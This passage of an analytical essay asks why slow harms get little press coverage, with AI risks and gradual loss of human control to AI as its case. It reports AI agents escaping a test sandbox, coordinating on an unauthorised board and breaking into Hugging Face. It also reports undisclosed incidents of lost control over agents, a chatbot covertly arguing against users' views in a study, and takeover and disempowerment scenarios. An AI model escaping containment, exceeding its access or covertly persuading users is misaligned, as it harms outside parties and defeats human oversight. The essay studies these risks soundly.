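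Many of the climate events were planned meetings and reports. Researchers publish thousands of climate papers on no particular timetable. Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, spend years assessing them. Government delegates then approve a summary line by line, and the panel releases it on a date that newsrooms know in advance. This gives newspapers a story about a decades-long process that they can print the next morning. In this sense a scheduled report is a manufactured event, though its findings are real. Worldwide climate coverage in 2018 peaked in October, according to MeCCO's *2018 Year End Retrospective* (2018). The IPCC published its report on 1.5°C of warming that month.

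The IPCC dates from 1988, but biodiversity had no equivalent panel until governments created IPBES in 2012. A panel does not automatically bring coverage, though. Climate change did not overtake biodiversity in these newspapers until after 2000. The countries in the main biodiversity treaty have also held regular conferences since 1994, which most editors ignored. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* makes a similar point about statistics, which often have no effect unless an interest group or agency uses them to argue for something.

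Other differences probably matter at least as much. People can connect climate change with the weather. *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (Ungar, 1992) found that scientists' claims drew little public attention until the American drought of 1988. Interest then fell as the drought became less of a worry. Legagneux and colleagues add that climate policy has a simple target, 1.5 or 2°C, and that the dispute with climate sceptics gave reporters a conflict to cover. Biodiversity loss happens in thousands of places for different local reasons, and no single number sums it up.

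The size of the gap also depends on the search terms. An article about disappearing bees counted only if it used a term such as "biodiversity" or "endangered species", whereas almost any article about the climate would contain "climate change" or "global warming". The researchers tried other terms and got similar results. However, their method missed considerable press coverage of an IPBES report on pollinators, so it probably exaggerates the neglect of biodiversity. They suggested that coverage of biodiversity might grow, as coverage of climate change had 10 to 15 years after the IPCC was created. For IPBES, that would mean between 2022 and 2027, so a new count could soon test the idea.

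### Comparing the routes

| Route | Example | What it gave reporters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking image | Maps of the ozone hole | A gradual loss with a visible edge | Can mislead people about the cause or the place |
| Named victims | The seven subpostmasters of 2009 | People to interview | Did not interest most national editors |
| Litigation | The High Court case of 2018 | Dates, documents and legal protection | Expensive, and institutions can use it to silence people |
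| Scheduled reports | The IPCC | A date known in advance | Editors can ignore them, as they did with biodiversity |
| Specialist reporters | *Computer Weekly* | Evidence that others could build on | Few readers |
| Television drama | *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* | A public that already cared | Needs a story with an established plot |

These routes worked best in combination, usually with evidence of the harm first and then an image or drama that could bring it to a mass audience. Chemists and Antarctic observers provided the evidence for ozone, and a trade magazine provided it for Horizon. Horizon reached a mass audience almost fifteen years after the first article. The first ozone coverage took only months, which suggests that a slow harm need not take long to become news if an organisation with access to reporters promotes it early, as Molotch and Lester would have predicted.

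Some of these routes don't work for many slow harms. Litigation requires a victim with a provable loss and a defendant who caused it. The subpostmasters had one opponent, and a small number of companies made CFCs, but nobody could sue a single defendant for the general decline of insects. Scheduled reports can cover almost any measurable harm, so they are probably the most widely useful route, but they need a government or institution willing to pay for them year after year.

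Coverage that depends on a specialist reporter is the most easily lost. Thomson left *Computer Weekly* soon after her first article on the subpostmasters, and they would have lost their most persistent outlet if the magazine had not given the story to someone else.

### Harms that never became news

A list of slow harms that became news leaves out the ones that did not, which makes it easy to misjudge what helps a harm become news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of 200 slow harms become famous and eight of those ten had a striking image. If 152 of the other 190 had one too, the proportion is 80% in both groups and the image made no difference. Historians who study only the famous ten could not discover this, and might conclude that the image helped.

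Lawrence's study has the same limit, because every incident she studied had appeared in one of two newspapers. She notes that police use force far more often than the press reports.

Capture is a rare example of a slow harm that nearly didn't become news. It came from the same institution as Horizon and may have hurt the same kind of people in the same way, yet it received little attention until Horizon became a national scandal. Reporters could then cover it as part of that story. Without ITV's drama, Capture might have remained unknown, and nobody would have counted it as a failure of the press.

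Comparing successes with similar failures is a partial solution. One such comparison is between Greta Thunberg and Mari Copeny, a child campaigner from Flint. It also shows that coverage is a poor measure of results. Copeny never set off a media storm, but UC Davis credits her message to President Obama with leading to $170 million in federal money for the city's water crisis.

A better test would start from the warnings. Researchers could list every gradual hazard that national science academies warned about in, say, 1990, record which had images, victims, lawsuits or regular reports, and track which became news over the following decades. They would also have to check which warnings proved right, because ignoring a false alarm was not an editorial mistake. The list would still omit harms that no academy had noticed, as a list made in 2004 would have omitted Horizon.

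## What the record of AI news shows

Historians usually study a slow harm after it has become famous, but researchers can count news coverage of AI while the harms are still developing and nobody knows which warnings will prove right. They cannot compare those counts with measured damage, as Ritchie and her colleagues did for causes of death, because most AI risks have no records comparable to death certificates.

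### Counts of AI risks in the news

In two studies, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos counted the risks that news articles about AI mention. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), they analysed 12,385 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to find articles that mentioned a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into seven categories of risk. An article could count in several categories.

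Outlets in South Africa and the United States wrote most often about socioeconomic and environmental risks (44.6% and 37.3% of articles, respectively). In the other four countries, outlets wrote more often about malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Human-computer interaction, which covers over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, was the rarest category overall, appearing in 9.3% of the articles.

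The other study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), applied different categories to 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period.

| Category | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, deception in elections |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Invasion of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity |
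| Content safety | 8.3% | Abusive images, toxic speech |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, AI systems starting wars |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use, mining for metals |

Slowness does not explain this ranking. Environmental damage from AI's energy and water use builds up gradually, and it came last. But job losses and other economic harms also tend to build up gradually, and they appeared in 25.3% of the articles, nearly fourteen times as many. Most readers have a job or depend on someone who does, so the difference fits McCombs's finding that relevance matters. Layoffs also happen on particular dates, which gives reporters an event to cover.

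Neither study reports a figure for gradual loss of human control, and parts of the subject fall into different categories. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues classed over-reliance on AI for decisions as a cognitive risk and loss of control that ends in nuclear war as an existential risk. They classed the danger that finance becomes too complicated for any human to understand as a societal risk, along with other economic effects. Newspapers could therefore have covered much of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* without the results showing it.

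The counts are also least reliable in the categories where gradual loss of control would be most likely to appear. The 27-country study had a category called "Structure/Power", but the researchers left it out of the results because GPT-4o classified it so poorly. In the six-country study, the model averaged 0.90 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, but its lowest score was 0.76, for human-computer interaction, so the 9.3% is a rough figure.

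Both samples consist of articles that anyone can read for free. In the six-country study, the researchers collected 921,057 web addresses and kept the 178,172 that came from a list of established news sites. They could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of those articles because the rest were missing or behind a paywall or sign-up page. Galtung and Ruge thought that elite newspapers reported long-term developments more than others did, and many of those newspapers now charge readers, so the samples may understate coverage of AI's slower effects.

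Allaham and colleagues had no measure of harm available, so they compared the news with expert opinion, using an MIT repository that combines 56 classifications of AI risk from universities, governments and industry. Misinformation ranked last of the seven categories among the experts but was more prominent in the news. Malicious use ranked third among the experts and second in the news. But expert opinion is a poor substitute for measured harm, because experts can overlook a slow harm too.

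An outlet's political leaning also seems to affect which AI risks its readers see. In the six-country study's American sample, right-biased outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-biased outlets wrote about doctors who accept AI output without enough scrutiny. Failing to check that output is the sort of small step that could contribute to a gradual loss of control. But right-biased outlets also wrote about a gradual harm, AI weakening human relationships. These are examples rather than counts, though in the 27-country study, existential risks did appear in a larger share of right-biased articles (9.1%) than of left-biased ones (6.8%).

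The two studies share a team, a source of articles and a period, so they are not independent. Their totals pool almost three years of news, so they do not show whether coverage jumped after particular events. Both samples end in October 2024, before the incidents that made AI a much bigger story in 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction) could hack. Some agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates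 AI models.

The break-in would score highly on Galtung and Ruge's factors. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it lasted roughly two and a half days. It was unexpected and involved prominent companies in a powerful country. Reporters could not treat the agents as people, but they could quote the companies' executives. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who found it "quite mind-blowing" that it had all happened autonomously.

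The direct damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Journalists still had good reason to cover the story, because a new kind of near miss can be more informative than a larger but more familiar accident, and this one was evidence of what AI agents could do without instructions.

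State officials then gave reporters reasons to return to the subject. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* describes a letter of 3 August from fifteen Republican attorneys general, who told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, the usual first step before a lawsuit. The break-in was already over, but the office of the Iowa Attorney General, who led the group, announced that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to make its products safe posed an imminent risk to their states.

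California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost seventeen weeks after the company announced the break-in. Boone (2026) covered the lawsuit for the Associated Press in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Huo (2026) reported for the American public radio network NPR, in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, that Bonta considered the attack "entirely foreseeable". China's state news agency also covered the lawsuit, as did Singapore's The Straits Times in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

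The lawsuit also brought a more gradual development into the news. Boone mentioned OpenAI research which found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. That finding would not have appeared in a general newspaper on 17 November on its own merits, but Bonta had cited it against the company, so it became part of the day's story as background to the lawsuit.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the case seemed to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The defence is convenient, but if he is right, a story with one defendant could mislead in the same way as a story about a few bad police officers. Readers might expect a judgment against OpenAI to solve the problem.

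### The estimate that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research

Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings from its own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of several measures that would help the public follow how far AI is building its own successors. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March and adds that Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work measured.

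Journalists did cover this trend. Reuters reported the estimate on 17 September, the day Anthropic published it, as did the technology site Engadget (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*) and the trade site SiliconANGLE (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Engadget's headline put "leads" in quotation marks, perhaps because the word is ambiguous. Readers understand a break-in without explanation, but they need to be told what it means for software to lead research that people supervise.

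The subject had also been in the news in June, when The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It returned in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) covered the assessment for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, connecting it with Anthropic's coming stock market debut and with an essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. These connections added a famous person and a hint of hypocrisy to a story about gradual change.

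The main occasions for coverage of the two subjects in 2026 were:

| Date | Break-in at Hugging Face | AI's role in Anthropic's work |
|---|---|---|
| June | | Claude writes 80% of the company's code |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the break-in | |
| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI | |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | |
| 17 September | | Anthropic publishes the 26% estimate |
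| 30 September | California subpoenas OpenAI | |
| 5 November | | METR publishes its assessment |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | |

This list shows when there was something to report, but not how much coverage it got. Without a count of articles, there is no basis for saying that the break-in got even twice as much coverage.

The list shows who controlled the supply of news. After the first announcement of the break-in, prosecutors kept it in the news, and OpenAI could not stop them. News about the trend came from Anthropic or from evaluators it had invited in. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Reporters could therefore repeat METR's conclusion but could not check much of the evidence for it. Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, which would give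 newsrooms something like the IPCC's scheduled reports, but it could drop the plan.

The contrast doesn't cleanly test whether slowness reduces coverage. A break-in harms an outside company and may break the law. Using AI for research is legal and may not be harmful, so prosecutors would have had no reason to pursue it even if the change had come overnight. The trend was also extremely fast by the standards of slow harms. The share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, enough to pass any growth threshold an editor might apply. If it had risen by one percentage point a year, there might have been no story in September.

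### How incident databases choose their cases

The break-in is easy to record as an AI incident because it has a date, a victim and a company responsible for the agents, but the 26% estimate has no obvious place in a list of incidents. This matters because researchers and governments use such lists to learn what harm AI is doing.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near-harm. People submit reports, and editors decide which ones qualify. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. The OECD defines an incident more broadly, as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI leads to harm, including injury, violations of rights and damage to communities or the environment. It also defines hazards,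 which could plausibly lead to an incident but have not yet done so.

The OECD's "series of events" could include a gradual harm, but in practice a reporter first has to notice the series and write about it. Allaham and colleagues point out that both databases document harms as the news media describe them. When they used the AI Incident Database to choose search terms for their six-country study, they found 2,724 articles attached to 529 incidents, or about five per incident. A harm that no journalist has written about is much less likely to appear in these databases.

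Suppose AI causes 100 sudden harms and 100 gradual ones of equal seriousness. Journalists report 60 of the sudden harms and five of the gradual ones, and a database records everything they report. Sudden harms then make up 92% of its 65 entries. A government that set its priorities by counting entries would be misled into putting almost all its effort into half of the problem. In Galtung and Ruge's terms, the database is another link in the chain from event to reader. Even if its editors had no preference for sudden events, they could not recover the harms left out earlier in the chain.

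*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of reports that didn't fit the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident. It proposes recording them separately as "issues", meaning risks of a harm event. This allows the database to include some warnings, but a gradual harm may not fit either category, because it can already be happening without ever producing an incident.

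Journalists can also find harms that companies would rather not report. Allaham and colleagues cite a child benefit scandal in the Netherlands and COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The harm in such cases is spread over many separate decisions, and someone has to put them together, as *Computer Weekly* did with the subpostmasters. Investigations therefore improve a database that draws on the news, although journalists' preference for sudden events also skews it.

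Companies' own records could fill some gaps. Xinhua reported that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is correct, secrecy rather than slowness kept about two thirds of these incidents out of the news, since they were sudden events. METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI announced in September that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI.

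Even a complete incident log would leave out events too small to count as incidents, and Anthropic's September figures show how many of these there can be. KSL reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Anthropic screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Many were probably harmless mistakes, and few if any would make a news story or a database entry. But a doubling of that rate over two years would be worth knowing about, and it could be shown only if someone kept publishing the rate.

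### Which AI harms get attention

Polls by Quinnipiac and Gallup found that many Americans worry about AI, but some of its gradual harms are much easier than others for people to notice in their own lives. If data centres push up the price of electricity, for example, customers can see the increase by comparing their monthly bills, which is more likely to worry them than a national total of energy use. Parents whose child spends hours with a chatbot can talk to a reporter. Both problems can build up gradually and still become news without a disaster.

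Neither problem is directly about people losing control of their institutions. Job losses come closer, since Kulveit and colleagues think paid work is one of the things that give people influence. But an article about layoffs need not mention influence, so readers may hear a great deal about one step in the process without hearing where Kulveit and colleagues think it leads.

Lawsuits also draw attention to some gradual harms. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) opens with the accusation that the company knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while hiding serious risks, a familiar kind of story about a powerful company's deception. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the American privacy group EPIC, reports that the complaint also alleges a much slower harm, that users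 "have lost critical thinking skills". On its own, that claim would be hard to turn into news, because a decline in someone's thinking can't be dated to a particular day.

The Florida and California cases also show that litigation may be more useful for slow harms than the Post Office case suggests. The subpostmasters had to show what Horizon had done to each of them. Both states instead accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which in California involves interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. A state may therefore be able to sue over damage spread thinly across the population. It still needs a defendant, and one is easier to find when the damage comes from one company's chatbot than when it comes from thousands of firms that each hand over a few decisions to software.

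### Whether existential risk crowds out other harms

Some critics argue that dramatic predictions of human extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

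Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about existential risk made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Article counts also give little support to the critics. In the 27-country study, societal risks appeared in seven times as many articles as existential risks, so existential risk did not dominate the news before late 2024.

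But these experiments measured concern, which is less limited than attention or newspaper space. An editor with room for one AI story may still choose a frightening prediction over a report on discrimination, as happens with other subjects when news pressure is high. Experiments that show readers different headlines cannot measure how often editors make that choice.

Gradual loss of human control also fits poorly into Hoes and Gilardi's comparison, because it is neither a sudden catastrophe nor simply one of today's harms. Headlines about extinction might make people more receptive to the argument that humans could lose control in small steps. They might also lead people to expect a single sudden disaster, and so to see no danger when a firm leaves its hiring to software. In a further experiment, researchers could describe a sudden catastrophe to some participants and a gradual loss of control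 to others, then ask both groups which everyday changes they would consider warning signs.

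## Would a gradual loss of human control be reported?

No newsroom has yet had to cover a society handing control to AI over many years, so any answer is a forecast. That forecast depends on how the process would work, because this would affect what reporters could see while it was under way.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Step by step, the argument that Kulveit and colleagues make runs roughly as follows:

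1. The economy, culture and the state shape people's lives, and at present they serve people fairly well.
2. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to take people into account because they cannot run without people's work.
3. AI systems can do more and more of that work, often at lower cost.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. People also lose some of their means of steering, such as wages to spend or labour to withhold.
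5. Losing influence over one system weakens people's hold on the others. A company that makes its money without employees can spend some of it on lobbying against limits on AI.
6. If all three systems drift in this way, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

People could lose control in this way without anyone planning it or any AI disobeying. Suppose two insurers sell the same policy. One pays 400 people to judge claims, while the other uses AI and twenty people and charges less. Customers move to the cheaper insurer, and its rival has to copy it or close. People now have less say over how insurers judge claims, although everyone acted sensibly and nobody decided that this should happen. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that building AI systems that do what their designers intend would not be enough, because competition would still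 drive organisations to replace people.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives citizens some power even between elections. For example, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not. Songs and political ideas used to spread only if people thought them worth repeating. If AI systems produce much of what people read and hear, people's judgement will have less effect on which ideas survive.

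*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the result to states that depend on oil revenue. Such a government earns most of its money without its citizens' labour, so it has less incentive to look after them. The paper's claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway also has a lot of oil but has remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when the oil was found. The comparison suggests that governments can, but need not, become less responsive when they stop needing taxpayers.

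People might also get richer while this was happening. The cup of coffee in Kulveit and colleagues' example could keep getting cheaper and better for years before anyone had trouble paying for it. Reporters who looked for harm in prices or living standards would find improvement.

### Earlier versions and objections

The idea is older than the term "gradual disempowerment". In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a world "going out with a whimper", in which people slowly lose their hold on power. In his account, AI makes people much better at getting what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, which may not be what they want. He thought the early stages would look much like companies lobbying against the public interest. If so, reporters would struggle to distinguish those stages from ordinary politics, and the official figures they rely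 on might be improving.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lost jobs weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative scenario would be easier to report than Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, because many of the disruptions would be events with dates and victims. The difficulty would be seeing that they were connected, as it was with the prosecutions of subpostmasters.

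In the discussion below Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that Dylan Matthews's *Vox* article about it seemed to describe a future without robot armies, although Christiano's second scenario included AI systems that control the military. Christiano agreed that *Vox* had misunderstood what he meant by "influence", and accepted that his own wording was partly to blame. The article made the scenario milder, whereas Galtung and Ruge would have expected a reporter to make it more dramatic. One article is very weak evidence, but it shows that readers can miss the point even when a journalist covers the subject.

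Shulman also doubted that people could stay partly in control for long. He argued that if AI systems did roughly what people wanted, people would use them to build better ones and undo the damage. If people had already lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano expected a slow phase but conceded that it might look brief to an onlooker, with perhaps a year or so before an open takeover. On that view, gradual loss of control is hardly a slow harm, and theories about problems that last thirty years may not apply to it.

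*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long interruption would give governments time to adapt. But in the example above, AI only has to be slightly better and cheaper than the insurers' staff, so a slowdown might delay the process without preventing it.

People can also depend on a system without being powerless over it. A town depends completely on its water company, but its residents may still be able to have the managers replaced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as requiring both the loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. It also notes that people would have to decide which forms of influence matter. Some people, for example, might be happy to give up making decisions about insurance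 claims.

Retired people are harder for the theory to explain. They do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies compete for their support because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still need workers and soldiers, most of whom expect to grow old themselves. No country has ever run without most people's work, so there is no historical evidence of whether the vote alone would be enough.

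### Scoring the process on the twelve news factors

The scores below use the same method as those for the factory fire and the air pollution. They are judgements, and three could reasonably be scored differently, so the table gives a strict score and a generous one.

| Factor | Strict | Generous | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0 | 0 | It takes years |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 | Each step is small, and nobody has an agreed measure of the total |
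| Unambiguity | 0 | 0 | People can see the same step as progress or as a loss |
| Meaningfulness | 1 | 1 | It affects readers' own work and government |
| Consonance | 0 | 1 | Many people expect AI to be dangerous, but perhaps in a sudden way |
| Unexpectedness | 0 | 0 | Everyone expects firms to use more AI |
| Continuity | 1 | 1 | AI is already in the news |
| Composition | 0 | 0 | No help from the day's other news |
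| Elite nations | 1 | 1 | The United States and China lead in AI |
| Elite people | 0 | 1 | Ordinary managers take most of the decisions, but famous executives talk about them |
| Reference to persons | 0 | 0 | No individual is responsible |
| Negativity | 0 | 1 | The outcome is bad, but many steps save time or money |
| Total | 3 | 6 | |

A total of 6 would just reach the threshold Galtung and Ruge used as an example, and 3 is close to the average Harcup and O'Neill found in published British stories. The method therefore does not clearly predict that the press would neglect a gradual loss of human control. It scores about as well as the air pollution did, mostly because it involves a subject editors already follow.

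But the news values of continuity and elite nations would help any story about AI, including a product launch or a fall in share prices. Newspapers could therefore publish far more about AI every year without publishing more about the loss of control. This neglect would probably be harder to notice than no AI coverage at all, since an editor accused of ignoring the problem could point to hundreds of articles about AI.

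Editors also judge one step at a time rather than the whole process. One step might be a council starting to use software to decide which families its social workers should visit. The local paper might cover this if the software had made a terrible mistake. If the software worked well, there would be little to report, though Kulveit and colleagues' argument would apply just as much.

### Why Downs's conditions fit badly

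The second of Downs's three conditions fits best. The arrangements that cause the problem would benefit powerful companies and most customers, at least for a long time. Reversing them would make services slower and more expensive. People might lose interest when they learned this, as Downs expected.

Downs's condition that a problem should lack exciting qualities fits only in part, because AI interests people but the software that approves a company's invoices does not. The public could therefore stay interested in AI in general while losing interest, or never taking any, in people handing everyday decisions over to it.

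Of Downs's conditions, a gradual loss of human control least fits the one that a minority suffers much more than the majority. That condition could hold at first, when the losses fall mainly on people in a few occupations, such as translators or junior programmers, but eventually most people would lose influence. Downs's reasoning suggests that attention to a problem should last longer as more people suffer from it.

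Lasting attention might not help much by then. Downs assumed that an alarmed public could still put pressure on its government, even if it soon got tired of doing so. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the public's ability to apply that pressure weakens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of people who notice the problem rises steadily from 10% to 80% over twenty years, while each person's influence over institutions falls steadily from 100% to 20% of its present level. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of public pressure, which rises from 10 to a peak of about 27 after about eleven years, when almost half of the public has noticed. It then falls to 16 by the end, because the loss of influence outweighs the growing number of people who notice.

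If something like this is right, the timing of coverage matters more than the amount. An article that persuades a thousand people early could achieve more than one that persuades several thousand later. This inference comes from a toy model, and it would fail if people's influence did not decline or if they could recover that influence quickly.

### Whether a dramatic incident would expose the problem

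Other slow harms have had focusing events, so anyone who expects the press to neglect a gradual loss of human control has to explain why AI would not have one too. AI systems are already causing incidents that could become focusing events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

However, an incident like that involves AI agents doing something they were not supposed to do, whereas in the gradual scenario AI systems can do exactly what their owners ask. A reader who learns about the danger from a break-in will probably want stronger barriers around AI systems. If engineers succeed in building them, companies may feel safer handing over more decisions, which could speed up the gradual loss of control. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

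In the same discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai worried that a vivid story about one AI danger could stick in readers' minds and lead them to think it was the main or only risk. He was talking about a written scenario, but the worry seems at least as strong for a real incident with pictures and a defendant.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which government follows a similar pattern. Officials repeatedly rush emergency relief to industries that visibly collapse, while people's slower loss of economic influence continues unchecked. Elections still take place, and representatives approve what the algorithms recommend. The scenario is speculation rather than evidence, but the pattern resembles the way earthquakes get attention at the expense of droughts.

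Some incidents would be more useful because they would give reporters a sudden event that was about delegation to AI. For example, an AI system that ran a city's benefits office might fail, and the council might find that no employee still knew how to do the work. Kasirzadeh's triggering event could also make the problem obvious, but in her account it comes when recovery is no longer possible. A trigger would therefore help only if it came early and resulted from delegation, and neither is guaranteed.

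### Whether specialists and officials could act anyway

Governments may not need public attention to act. The United States has given relief for droughts that television ignored, and regulators could likewise limit the use of AI in courts or tax offices without waiting for prominent news coverage.

Researchers have begun to propose measures, though no government has to adopt them. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues suggest estimating how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much influence, and strengthening people's own. Labour's share of national income is one possible indicator of lost influence. The paper on token taxes argues that governments should adopt such a tax early, before they lose the incentive.

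Researchers do not yet agree on what losing control to AI means, whereas officials who respond to droughts have an agreed idea of what a drought is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the debate as diverse and divided, and cites a 2024 paper by Bales that separates three ways AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them, by undermining their ability to get what they want, and by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. An official worried about the first might look for AI systems that give orders and find nothing wrong in a country where the third was well advanced.

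A more basic difference is that Kulveit and colleagues expect the state itself to become less responsive to people, whereas a drought in Kenya does not weaken the relief office in Washington. Officials may also be under pressure to use AI to save money. Quiet action by specialists is therefore most plausible in the early years, while governments still depend heavily on their citizens. It is also likely to be modest, because an expensive or unpopular restriction would probably need public support.

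### Changes that take months

Some AI trends, such as the one behind Anthropic's 26% estimate, move within months, whereas the usual argument for neglect assumes a slow change. Speed makes neglect less likely, but it doesn't make a good response more likely. Suppose an agency publishes an annual figure for the share of important decisions that organisations leave to AI, and it rises from 5% to 80%. Over thirty years, it would rise by 2.5 percentage points a year, and a reporter might struggle to find anything new in any one report. Over three years, it would rise by 25 points a year, which would almost certainly make headlines. But the agency would publish only three reports before the change was complete, so the public would have much less time to react.

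One company's research is also a poor guide to a whole society. Anthropic has unusually capable models, expert staff and strong reasons to use AI. A hospital or ministry has older computers, legal duties and perhaps a union to negotiate with, so the share of decisions it delegates to AI may rise much more slowly. Reporters could notice the fast trend inside AI companies but miss the slower one elsewhere, because only the companies publish figures.

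### Whether the harm is smaller than feared

Sparse coverage of a gradual loss of human control would be appropriate if little control were being lost. Research on persuasion is relevant to whether that is the case, because an AI system that could gradually change its users' opinions would have power over elections as well as culture.

AI is very persuasive in laboratory conditions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with world championship debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the humans chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. They also raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers. The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached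 experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

Those participants knew they were in an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something much closer to gradual influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

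The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an open attempt to persuade them.

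The effect of open persuasion would probably still be larger over time. In an earlier experiment with British participants, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to an AI remained a month later (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would be left, far more than the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, issues and countries.

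This is the best evidence against one slow form of AI influence, and it deserves more weight than a scenario. But economic policy may not come up often in ordinary chats, so some users may have seen few covert arguments. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. If the effect grew at a constant rate, it would reach about 6.5 points in a year, but there is no evidence that it would, and it might equally well stop growing or fade.

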